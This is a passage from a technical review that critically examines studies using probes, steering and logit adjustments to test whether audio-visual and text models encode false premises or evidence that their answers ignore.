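Cho and Park also took items on which the model's two answers had matched and applied the answer shift to only one version of each item. At the largest size, this produced disagreement on 77% to 100% of the items, compared with 5% to 25% when they shifted both versions. The model processes the two versions in separate runs, so changing one of two matching answers always makes them differ. The experiment therefore confirms that the shift changes answers, but it doesn't show that disagreement normally arises this way.

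These results concern disagreement between separate presentations, not false premises. The disagreement directions may partly track an item's difficulty, which is irrelevant to the answer, whereas a mismatch between "blue polo shirt" and a maroon shirt is relevant. A model's answer could therefore depend on the mismatch signal even if it doesn't depend on the disagreement signal. Cho and Park's result shows that a signal that a probe reads accurately at the last token can have no measurable effect on the answer. It is unknown whether this is true of the IMAVB signal, because Nguyen and colleagues did not shift hidden states along their probes' directions.

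### Mixed results in text and image models

Similar experiments on text models have had mixed results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) shifted the hidden states of seven models along the direction of a probe for factual errors. None of the six shift sizes tried on each model corrected any wrong answers. The paper gives two possible explanations, that the direction only correlates with errors or that the shift had the wrong size or position. Another possibility is that the models lacked the facts, which no shift along a single direction could supply.

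In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), shifting hidden states along a direction that predicts correctness changed accuracy on 617 questions by 9.1 percentage points from one end of the range of shifts to the other. Shifting them along control directions had no significant effect. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones, so a change in wording could explain part of the difference.

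One reason for such differences may be that a probe's direction combines features that affect the answer with features that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to give false answers to true-or-false questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly they affected the margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

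Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists (shared features) changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used for the rankings, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, probe-only features 8.5%, and random features 1.0%. The removals did not make the model more truthful. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

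If the IMAVB probes also combine both kinds of feature, shifting hidden states along a probe's direction might affect the answer only weakly, even if the model uses part of the signal. It is more promising to search directly for a direction that changes the answer, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Seeing or Knowing?* with six image models.

They used images that contradict common knowledge, such as a horse with five legs. A model should answer "5" when told to consider only the image and "4" when told to ignore it, and an item counts only if both answers are right. The models' average score was 14.7%. The researchers then dropped the instruction from the prompt and set the hidden state's component along one learned direction u to a constant c:

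h′ = h − u(uᵀh) + cu

With one constant for following the image and another for following prior knowledge, the average score rose to 37.7%. A random direction gave 5.9%.

This is good evidence that a single direction can control which source a model follows. But Li and colleagues trained u to have that effect in copies of the models they had already fine-tuned on the task. The original models might not use the same direction when they answer on their own. In IMAVB, one could similarly search for a direction that makes a model choose E or F on misleading questions but not on standard ones.

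### Feeding the probe's output into the scores

Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach, called probe-guided logit adjustment. It leaves the hidden states alone and changes only the scores of the answer letters. The pooled probe estimates the probability P that a question is misleading. The higher this probability, the more the adjustment adds to the logits of E and F:

Δ = max(L_A, L_B, L_C, L_D) − max(L_E, L_F)

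boost = sigmoid(γ(Pᵖ − θ)) × (sΔ + δ)

L_E′ = L_E + boost − β/2

L_F′ = L_F + boost + β/2

L stands for a logit, and Δ is how far the better rejection option scores below the best content option. The numbers γ, p and θ control how strongly the boost depends on the probe, while s and δ control its size. The number β is the model's average bias toward E over F on standard questions. The probe does not distinguish false visual details from false audible ones, so the choice between E and F depends on the model's own logits and on β.

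Suppose OLA receives the question about the blue polo shirt, and D ("red") has a logit of 9, E has 7 and F has 3, so the gap Δ is 2. Let the probe give P = 0.8 and let β be 1. Take γ = 2, p = 1, θ = 0.5, s = 1 and δ = 5, all among the values the researchers tried. The sigmoid is then 0.65 and the boost is 0.65 × 7 = 4.5. E rises to 11.0 and F to 8.0, so the answer changes from D to E. If the standard question about the maroon shirt had the same logits but P = 0.1, the boost would be 2.2, E would reach only 8.7, and the answer would stay D.

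The boost never falls to zero. With these settings, and ignoring β, the adjustment makes the model reject the premise whenever the gap Δ is below 1.8, even if the probe gives the question a 0% chance of being misleading. If the probe gives it a 100% chance, the limit rises to 13.6. With the softest settings the researchers tried, the sigmoid ranges only from 0.46 to 0.59, so every question gets nearly the same boost.

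For each model, Nguyen and colleagues tried 162 combinations of settings. They chose the best combination on four fifths of the 1,500 questions outside the probe's training set and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. The table shows the results, averaged over visual and audio questions. Balanced accuracy is the mean of standard accuracy and the detection rate.

| Model | Standard, before (%) | Standard, after (%) | Detection, before (%) | Detection, after (%) | Balanced, before (%) | Balanced, after (%) |
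|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.3 | 58.7 | 3.4 | 51.2 | 37.4 | 54.9 |
| OmniVinci | 73.4 | 53.8 | 3.3 | 52.2 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 66.7 | 55.5 | 8.3 | 51.3 | 37.5 | 53.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 52.8 | 31.6 | 49.2 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 71.9 | 54.7 | 4.5 | 59.3 | 38.2 | 57.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.4 | 52.0 | 7.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 43.5 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 68.2 | 46.2 | 8.1 | 64.1 | 38.2 | 55.1 |
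| Qwen3-Omni | 43.6 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 68.8 | 45.9 | 57.7 |
| Mean | 64.6 | 51.6 | 11.4 | 54.3 | 38.0 | 53.0 |

Balanced accuracy improved in all eight models, by 15 points on average. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the mismatch signal is "actionable". They also acknowledge that in seven of the models the adjustment makes rejection more likely rather than improving perception of the film.

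### The score for always rejecting

The 15 points mean little by themselves. A policy that always rejects the premise, choosing E for questions about something visible and F for questions about something audible, would get every misleading question right and every standard question wrong. Its balanced accuracy would be (0 + 100)/2 = 50%, a calculation that is not in the paper. It could choose between E and F from the question's wording alone, without ever checking a premise. The adjusted models average 53.0%, and two of them, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, score below 50%.

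The adjustment does better than random rejection, though, because the models still answer 51.6% of standard questions correctly. Switching a random share of their original answers to the appropriate rejection option would reach the same 54.3% detection rate only if the share were about 48%, and standard accuracy would then fall to about 33%.

Nguyen and colleagues found stronger evidence with a version that limited the loss of standard accuracy to 3 points per model. Mean detection still rose from 11.4% to 29.0%, and balanced accuracy rose by 9.9 points. To reach the same detection rate, random switching would lower standard accuracy by about 13 points. The limited adjustment must therefore have selected misleading questions much more often than standard ones.

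The exact size of this effect is uncertain because some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Mean standard accuracy is 66.9% under the 3-point limit, higher than the 64.6% before the adjustment. This increase is hard to explain because raising E and F can't correct a wrong choice among A to D, and most of these models already rarely reject standard questions. A 10-point limit also gives a larger gain than no limit (15.9 points against 15.0), even though every setting allowed under the limit is also available without it. Differences between test splits could explain some of this, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

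### The missing comparison without a probe

Nguyen and colleagues do not report a version of the adjustment that gives E and F the same boost on every question. This control matters because a constant boost would first overturn answers with a small gap Δ, many of which may be wrong anyway. The models' final logits also contain some information about the premise. In the seven models that rarely reject, the correct rejection option ranks second on 23.0% of misleading questions, while the same option ranks second on 15.2% of the matching standard questions. Some of the gain might therefore come from a threshold correction that needs no probe.

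The correction for preferring E over F also doesn't depend on the probe. Nguyen and colleagues credit it for the rise in Qwen3-Omni's standard accuracy, since that model chooses E far too often. Running the adjustment with β alone, then with a constant boost, then with the probe would show how much each part contributes.

The result for Baichuan-Omni-1.5 casts doubt on whether the probe explains most of the gain. Its probe is 97.0% accurate, far better than any other model's, but the model's balanced accuracy rises the least, by 6.7 points. A simpler rule could reject a question whenever the probe gives it more than a 50% probability of being misleading, and choose E or F from the question's subject. If the probe made errors equally often on misleading and ordinary questions, this rule would score about 81%, compared with 43.5% for the adjustment. Either the formula uses the probe's output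 poorly, or much of the other models' improvement comes from something else.

The same kind of rule would also work without hidden states. The word-frequency classifier averages 72.4% accuracy across visual and audio questions, about the same as the pooled probes of most models. Combined with OLA's original answers, it would detect about 72% of misleading questions and keep about 52% standard accuracy, again assuming equal error rates. Balanced accuracy would then be 62%, higher than the 54.9% OLA reached with the adjustment. The comparison is rough, partly because the classifier probably had more training questions than the probe. Still, a rise in balanced accuracy does not show that the useful information came from the film.

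The adjustment shows that a program outside the model can read a signal from the hidden states and use it to improve the answers. It doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal, because the change comes after the last layer, when no part of the model has to respond to it. A direct test would shift OLA's last-token state towards "misleading" in a middle layer and let the remaining layers run normally. If OLA then chose E or F more often than after random shifts of the same length, that would show that its later layers can turn the signal into a rejection. To show that OLA normally relies on the signal, researchers would also have to weaken it on questions that OLA already rejects correctly and find that some of those rejections disappear.

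## Hidden knowledge or a misplaced decision threshold

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models they tested encode a mismatch but fail to act on it. A simpler explanation for the same low detection rates could be that the models' output scores already contain the information, but a general preference for answering keeps them from choosing the rejection option. Suppose OLA gives D ("red") a logit of 9 on both versions of the polo shirt question, but gives E, the rejection option, a logit of 7 when the premise is false and 4 when it is true. It answers D both times, but E is 2 points behind in the first case and 5 points behind in the second. A rule that picked E whenever it came within 3.5 points of the best content option would get both questions right without using any hidden states.

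So whether a model knows more than it expresses depends on what counts as expression. In this example, the mismatch is hidden if only the chosen letter counts, but not if the scores count too.

### A definition based on ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, count the scores. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers to a question about it:

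K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

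One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates include two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability that Gemma 2 9B generates each answer ranks only three pairs correctly, because the model strongly favours "BMW". A second external method uses the probability that the model replies "True" when shown an answer, and ranks five pairs correctly. A linear probe ranks all eight correctly.

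The full test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external method. The relative difference was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, and 12.5% in a smaller test of Qwen3-32B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

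A constant bias can't explain this gap, because K compares answers to the same question and doesn't change if the same number is added to every score. A bias towards particular answers could still lower K, for example if a model favours "BMW" because the name is common. None of the three external methods that Gekhman and colleagues tested corrects for how likely an answer is without the question, although their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external method. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, while the external methods had no training. The people, companies and works in the training set didn't appear in the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising facts, but it may have learned to correct for some of the model's biases.

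### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studies a case in which a constant bias explains most of the gap. The researchers gave text models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. The 1,200 items are 600 valid conclusions and 600 copies, each with one change that makes it invalid. Most changes add or remove a negation. Others swap two things, so that "the application builds successfully" and "the module is tested" become "the module builds successfully" and "the application is tested".

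The 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. It still answered YES every time when the researchers reversed the order of the options. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of them correctly. The items follow 30 argument structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure it had not been trained on.

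They also removed the premises from the prompt, the text equivalent of withholding the film in IMAVB. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, so much of its success came from the conclusions themselves. For example, adding a negation often makes a sentence seem less plausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but with the roles exchanged, a probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. On those items, the signal must come mostly from comparing the conclusion with the premises.

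The researchers then looked at the margin between the model's two answers:

m = logit of YES − logit of NO

The model answers YES whenever the margin m is above 0. m was above 0 on every item, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. But m tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887, and computing it requires no probe or training. Villuri and colleagues replaced the threshold of 0 with one of about 2.93, which they fitted on 29 argument structures and tested on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but only because half the items were known to be valid.

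The new threshold thus closes 31 points of the 40-point accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe. Villuri and colleagues call the probe's remaining advantage "real but thin", based on an AUC difference of 0.076, but in accuracy it is about nine points, which is not negligible.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as using the fitted threshold. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above 0 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC hardly changed. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

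| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the two larger models, the margin ranks the items almost as well as the probe. The 8B model's accuracy is lower for a different reason. Of its 1,200 responses, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. The smaller model's bias toward YES does not seem to come from training to please users, because the version of Qwen3-0.6B without instruction training also answered YES almost every time.

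Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. In another 30 combinations, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, which changing the threshold cannot fix. This result is relevant to IMAVB because models there have to express a rejection through the letters E and F.

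The paper claims that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This claim is too broad to rest on artificial logic problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also doesn't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, whose measure of knowledge is unaffected by a constant bias.

### Three causes of the same behaviour

If a model always gives the same answer, its behaviour alone can't show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the margin with a probe. The table illustrates these cases with two valid and two invalid conclusions. All the margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time.

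| Case | Margins, valid | Margins, invalid | Probe scores, valid | Probe scores, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 6, 5 | 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Concealed | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Absent | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

In the miscalibrated case, the margin's AUC is 1, and a threshold of 4 corrects every answer. In the concealed case, the margin's AUC is 0.5, and every threshold gives 50% accuracy. A probe still separates the items perfectly, so the information exists in the hidden states but doesn't affect the margin. When the signal is absent, the probe's AUC is also 0.5, so access to the hidden states doesn't help. "Absent" is slightly too strong, since a linear probe can miss information that the model holds in a more complicated form.

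Real models fall between these cases. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, but the probe also recovers some information that the margin does not. Villuri and colleagues also asked the model whether an ant ends up at a given position after a series of moves. The false positions were the true end positions of other ants, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the model mostly failed to work out the answer.

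With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's advantage of about 0.12 is larger than in the logic task, although the model did worse overall. Hidden states may therefore add more information beyond the margin when a model has only partly worked out the answer. The audio-visual models may well be in this position, since they are far from perfect even at ordinary questions about the clips.

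### The choice of output score

A probe can seem to beat a model's outputs because the comparison uses a poor output score. For multiple-choice questions, the choice of score matters a great deal. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods, cloze and lettered scoring. Cloze scoring adds each option to the question separately and measures the probability the model assigns to the option's text. Lettered scoring shows all the options together and compares the probabilities of their letters.

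Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, compared hidden states with both kinds of score in 12 text models. They took the average hidden state for correct answers to 50 labelled questions, subtracted the average for incorrect answers, and scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along the resulting direction. On three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, this method beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, which would have looked like hidden knowledge to a researcher who used only cloze scoring. But it lost to the best lettered score in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

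Even with 200 labelled questions for training, the direction was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind. A logistic-regression probe did about as well as the direction, so a poor choice of classifier probably doesn't explain the gap.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. In Qwen2.5-14B, the two were about equally accurate. A direction based on the answers alone kept 96% of the original direction's accuracy, so most of the advantage seems to come from recognising true statements. Armstrong and colleagues therefore found a substantial advantage for hidden states mainly on questions that have a popular but false answer.

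Two other studies compared probes with stronger baselines and found little advantage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states gave only a 2.4-percentage-point improvement over features of the prompt, including the question's category, in predicting whether an answer would be correct. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) examined models that write code by repeatedly revising a whole draft. Probes could predict whether the code was correct, but had no consistent advantage over the models' own confidence.

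### Probes on another model's hidden states

Even a probe that beats the output scores may rely on information that any capable model could infer from the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes to predict whether a text model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own hidden states for the question, and others used a different model's hidden states for the same question. The three main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

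Over all the test questions, a model's own states were not generally better than another model's for predicting whether it would answer correctly. On factual questions, they were slightly better for Gemma but not for Llama or Qwen, and on mathematics they were no better for any model. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong in about 80% of cases, so a probe that used Llama's states to predict Llama's success would also predict Qwen's fairly well.

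They then tested the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, the model's own states now gave an AUC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative, roughly 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. On mathematics questions, they still gave no advantage. Restricting the test to these questions probably enlarges the advantage on factual ones, because any sign in Llama's states that Llama will succeed leads to the wrong prediction for Qwen. Still, the advantage is evidence that at least some models' states contain information about their own success that other models' states lack.

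IMAVB's labels, by contrast, describe the question and the film. A premise that contradicts the film does so for every model, so probes on both OLA and Qwen2.5-Omni should be able to detect the contradiction. Similar probe scores across models are therefore not evidence against a mismatch signal. To look for information specific to OLA, researchers would have to compare how well probes on OLA's states and probes on Qwen2.5-Omni's states predict which false premises OLA accepts.

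### Detection rates and probe accuracies in IMAVB

The IMAVB study reports that OLA detects 6.8% of false visual premises, while its headline visual probe is 84.0% accurate. The 77-point difference does not measure how much information the model fails to use, because the two numbers have different baselines. A model that never rejects a premise has a detection rate of 0% but still classifies half of a balanced set of questions correctly.

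If OLA never rejected a true premise, its 6.8% detection rate would correspond to 53.4% accuracy at telling true visual premises from false ones. A probe trained on the same balanced set, before any removal of wording, is 82.8% accurate. Much of this gap of about 29 points could come from wording, since the word-frequency classifier is 73.4% accurate.

The two numbers also reflect different thresholds. Training fits the probe's threshold to the labels, while OLA rejects a premise only if E or F outscores every content option. OLA must also choose correctly between E and F. The same comparison would give Qwen3-0.6B a detection rate of 0% and a probe accuracy of 89.8% in the logic task, even though a single new threshold closes most of its gap.

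### The rejection option in second place

Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed the threshold explanation by checking how highly the models ranked the correct rejection option. In the seven models that rarely reject premises, this option came second on 23.0% of the misleading questions (25.8% of the visual ones and 20.2% of the audio ones), compared with 15.2% of the standard versions. If all six options were equally likely to come second, the rate would be 16.7%.

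The standard versions are a better reference than this chance level because these models strongly prefer content options. The false premise therefore affects the output scores, although part of the effect could come from implausible wording rather than the film. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 showed almost no difference, with 16.6% on misleading questions and 16.1% on standard ones.

The effect is small. A rule that flagged a question as misleading whenever the relevant rejection option ranked first or second would flag 29.1% of the misleading questions and at least 15.2% of the standard ones, for an accuracy of at most 57%. The pooled probes of most of these models reach 70% to 72%. But ranks don't measure the margin between options, so an option that loses by 0.1 counts the same as one that loses by 10. A threshold on the margin itself could do better.

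The true-or-false prompts provide a second clue. If a model's scores rank premises well, most of the premises it rejects should be false, even if it rejects too few. OLA rejected 26.0% of the true visual premises and 34.8% of the false ones. If its scores had separated them as well as Qwen3-0.6B's margin separates valid from invalid conclusions, OLA would have rejected about 86% of the false ones. With the same separation, Qwen2.5-Omni would have rejected about 51% of the false premises, but it rejected only 5.8%. These estimates, which are not in the paper, assume that the scores for true and false premises form bell curves of equal width.

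On the same assumption, the visual results imply a margin AUC between 0.50 and 0.65 for all eight open models, so a misplaced threshold is unlikely to be the main explanation in the true-or-false format. The results don't show whether the models lack the information in that format or have it and fail to report it, because Nguyen and colleagues trained their probes on hidden states from the six-option prompt.

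The decline in probe accuracy towards the final layer also limits what a new threshold could do. By that layer, the pooled probe has lost about 41% of its advantage over guessing for OLA, and 26% to 40% for five other models, excluding Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Qwen3-Omni. A new threshold on the output scores can't restore information that is no longer in the final hidden state, although the information may still be there in a form that is harder to decode with the probe.

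### Two patterns in the logit lens

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the logit lens to every layer and recorded the highest average probability of the correct letter. They describe two patterns.

In OLA, Qwen2.5-Omni, Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni, Video-SALMONN-2 and Qwen3-Omni, the lens gives the correct letter a substantial probability on at least some kinds of question. For OLA, this probability peaks at 0.704 on standard visual questions, 0.120 on misleading visual ones and 0.007 on misleading audio ones. Qwen3-Omni's peak is lower on standard visual questions (0.255) than on misleading ones (0.833). The researchers suggest that in these models the correct answer becomes readable in the middle layers and then fades.

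The peaks give only weak support for this reading, because they are close to how often each model answers with the correct letter. OLA answers 71.0% of standard visual questions correctly and rejects 6.8% of false visual premises. If it often favoured E in a middle layer and then switched to "red", its peak on misleading questions should be much higher than 0.120. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni fits this reading better, with a peak of 0.207 and a detection rate of 9.0%, but the correct letter still never becomes very probable.

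In OmniVinci, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the lens finds almost no signal at any layer, even on standard questions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these models hold the signal in directions that their output layers don't use, which would resemble the concealed case. But OmniVinci answers 75.4% of standard visual questions correctly, while the lens gives the correct letter a peak probability of only 0.005. At the final layer, the lens is the same as the model's ordinary output calculation, so the probability there should be much higher. Perhaps the reported peak leaves out the final layer, or the lens checked a different token from the one the model writes, such as a letter without the space before it. Such a measurement problem would not be evidence about how the models handle mismatches.

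The researchers caution that the two patterns describe what this lens shows and may not be stable properties of the models. They base their claim about internal representations on the probes instead.

### A margin AUC for each model

The missing number is easy to compute. Nguyen and colleagues stored the logits of all six options for all 2,000 questions, so no model has to process the films again. For visual questions, the margin would be

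m = L_E − max(L_A, L_B, L_C, L_D),

with L_F in place of L_E for audio questions. The comparison should use the same questions for the margin and the probe, and an AUC for both.

Suppose OLA's visual probe had an AUC of 0.88. If the margin had an AUC of 0.85, OLA would be mostly miscalibrated. A fixed bonus for E would then correct many of its answers, and most of the improvement from the probe-guided logit adjustment would be possible without a probe. If the margin's AUC were only 0.55, a new threshold would help little.

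A low margin AUC would not be enough to show that OLA detects a mismatch between the question and the film but does not report it. Because the probe can exploit wording, the comparison also needs a strong text-only classifier trained on the same questions. If the classifier's AUC were 0.87, the probe's result would be almost no evidence that OLA had compared the shirt's colour with the film.

A low result could also mean that OLA doesn't reliably connect the letter E with a wrong visual detail, as in the logic task with arbitrary letters. A second margin computed from the logits of TRUE and FALSE, and a probe trained on hidden states from the TRUE/FALSE prompt, would help distinguish this problem from a failure to use the mismatch. They would also make the comparison between OLA and Qwen3-Omni fairer, since AUC doesn't depend on whether a model rejects too few premises or too many.

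## The same question in models that only see or only hear

An audio-visual model that accepts the blue polo shirt processes film frames, a soundtrack and a question. In a vision-only or audio-only model, information can be lost in fewer places, and experimenters can more easily prepare two inputs that differ in a single property.

Such a model might hold two kinds of information that its answer doesn't reflect. One is the evidence, for example that the shirt is maroon. The other is whether the evidence matches the question, which a mismatch signal would have to contain. A model could encode the shirt's colour without ever comparing it with the word "blue" in the question.

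A linear probe can in principle distinguish these cases. Suppose a hidden state has one number for the colour in the question and one for the colour in the film, with 1 for blue and 0 for maroon. The states (0, 0) and (1, 1) are matches, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) are mismatches. No weighted sum of the two numbers with a threshold separates matches from mismatches. On a balanced set of such items, a linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already made the comparison. IMAVB's wording isn't balanced in this way, and most studies of single-sense models probe for the evidence rather than the comparison.

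### A colour that models encode but do not report

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten image models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour each object was. Each picture was paired with one of the same object in an ordinary colour, such as a yellow banana. Because the question was the same for both pictures, any difference between a model's two hidden states must come from the pictures.

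The researchers counted an item as a success if "blue" had a higher logit than "yellow" at the final layer. They measured the distance between the two pictures' hidden states at a layer before "blue" typically overtakes "yellow". If failures came from poor vision, this distance should be smaller on failures. But the average distance on successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average on failures, depending on the model.

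Probes for the colour gave a similar result in the seven smaller models. Their AUC was at least 0.865 about a tenth of the way through the layers and at least 0.987 halfway through. The early probes' average confidence differed by about 0.02 or less between successes and failures. The researchers acknowledge that a probe might be detecting features that merely accompany the colour.

The failure label is a bigger problem. InternVL2 follows the picture on 58% of items by the logit comparison, but its accuracy in a later experiment was 83.6% before any intervention. If the items in the two tests are comparable, more than half of its supposed failures were correct answers. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the colour in the picture ranks between 69th and 559th among possible next tokens. These models were probably about to begin a sentence, so comparing "blue" with "yellow" is weak evidence of what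 they would write. The label seems more reliable for DeepSeek-Janus-Pro, which follows the picture on roughly 90% of items by either measure. The probe's confidence was 0.991 on that model's 59 failures and 0.990 on its successes.

The researchers also report that models with a larger final gap between the two logits succeed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across seven models. But they defined success by the sign of that gap, so the correlation follows almost automatically from the definition.

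To test causation, they copied hidden states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, in a layer near the point where "blue" overtakes "yellow". Copying all tokens changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60% to 84% of cases, and the image tokens accounted for most of the effect. This confirms that the models use the image tokens when they answer correctly. The test doesn't explain the failures, because states from a yellow banana would be unlikely to move an answer towards "blue".

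Copying only the last token changed between 0% and 1% of answers in this way, which resembles Huang and Chang's result for the summary token in their counting model.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed the average difference between hidden states for unusual and ordinary pictures and added it to every token in an early layer. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, and by 2.0 to 3.8 points with a version based on a sparse autoencoder. In the best case, the change corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. These results are from the best of five layers, so selection may explain part of the gain. The average also covers many colours, so it can't supply the colour of a particular object, such as a blue banana. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against an unused colour signal.

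### Speech and sounds that lose to text

A model's behaviour alone can sometimes show that it had the evidence. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave four models short speech recordings, each with a transcript that changed one detail, such as "three cats" to "five cats". The models answered a two-option question about that detail. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told them to answer from the audio. The test has 57,602 items in eight languages.

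| Model | Correct from audio alone (%) | Follows the false transcript (%) | Minimum that the model can answer from audio but gets wrong with the transcript (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 16.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| Ultravox | 82.2 | 48.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9 | 63.2 | 41.1 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the share of items on which each model follows the transcript minus its error rate on audio alone. This is the minimum share of items that the model gets right from audio alone but gets wrong by following the transcript. It is a minimum because it assumes the model follows the transcript on every item it mishears.

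The recording comes before the transcript in the prompt, so in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio the transcript can't change the hidden states of the audio. If a model answers correctly from the audio alone but follows the transcript when given both, those hidden states still contain enough information for the correct answer, provided the text before the recording is the same in both tests. Even without a probe, this is good evidence that the model encodes information it does not use.

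The models can follow the instruction when both sources are text. When Billa replaced the recording with an automatic transcript, Gemini followed the false version in 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%.

Describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted cut Gemini's rate of following it from 19.0% to 3.8% on the English and Japanese items. This result is harder to interpret because, with only two options, a model that distrusts the transcript can choose the other option without using the recording.

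Ultravox may have learned the same shortcut in training. After Billa trained its language model on conflicts between the recording and the transcript, Ultravox followed the recording in 74.5% of new conflicts, up from 50.6%, but its accuracy on audio alone fell from 80.1% to 56.3%. The conflict prompt includes the warning and the prompt for correct transcripts doesn't, so the model could have learned to choose against the transcript whenever the warning appears.

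A question can also presuppose a sound that is not in the clip, much as IMAVB's misleading audio questions presuppose false details. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared asking models directly whether an absent sound was audible with asking about some detail of it. For sounds unrelated to the scene, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly accepted 10.9% when asked directly and 59.7% when the question presupposed them. The rates for Qwen2.5-Omni were 23.6% and 68.7%. Both kinds of question covered the same sounds, so Gemini must have rejected at least 48.8% of them when asked directly but accepted them when the question presupposed them.

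These rates cover only absent sounds, so a model that tends to answer "no" to direct questions would score well even without using the audio. With that caveat, the results suggest that the models often have the evidence but don't check it unless the question asks them to. If so, a question that presupposes a sound might produce no mismatch signal, because the model never compares the question with the audio. Seth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni's attention to the audio is lower when a question presupposes the sound. That fits this explanation, although attention weights alone are weak evidence.

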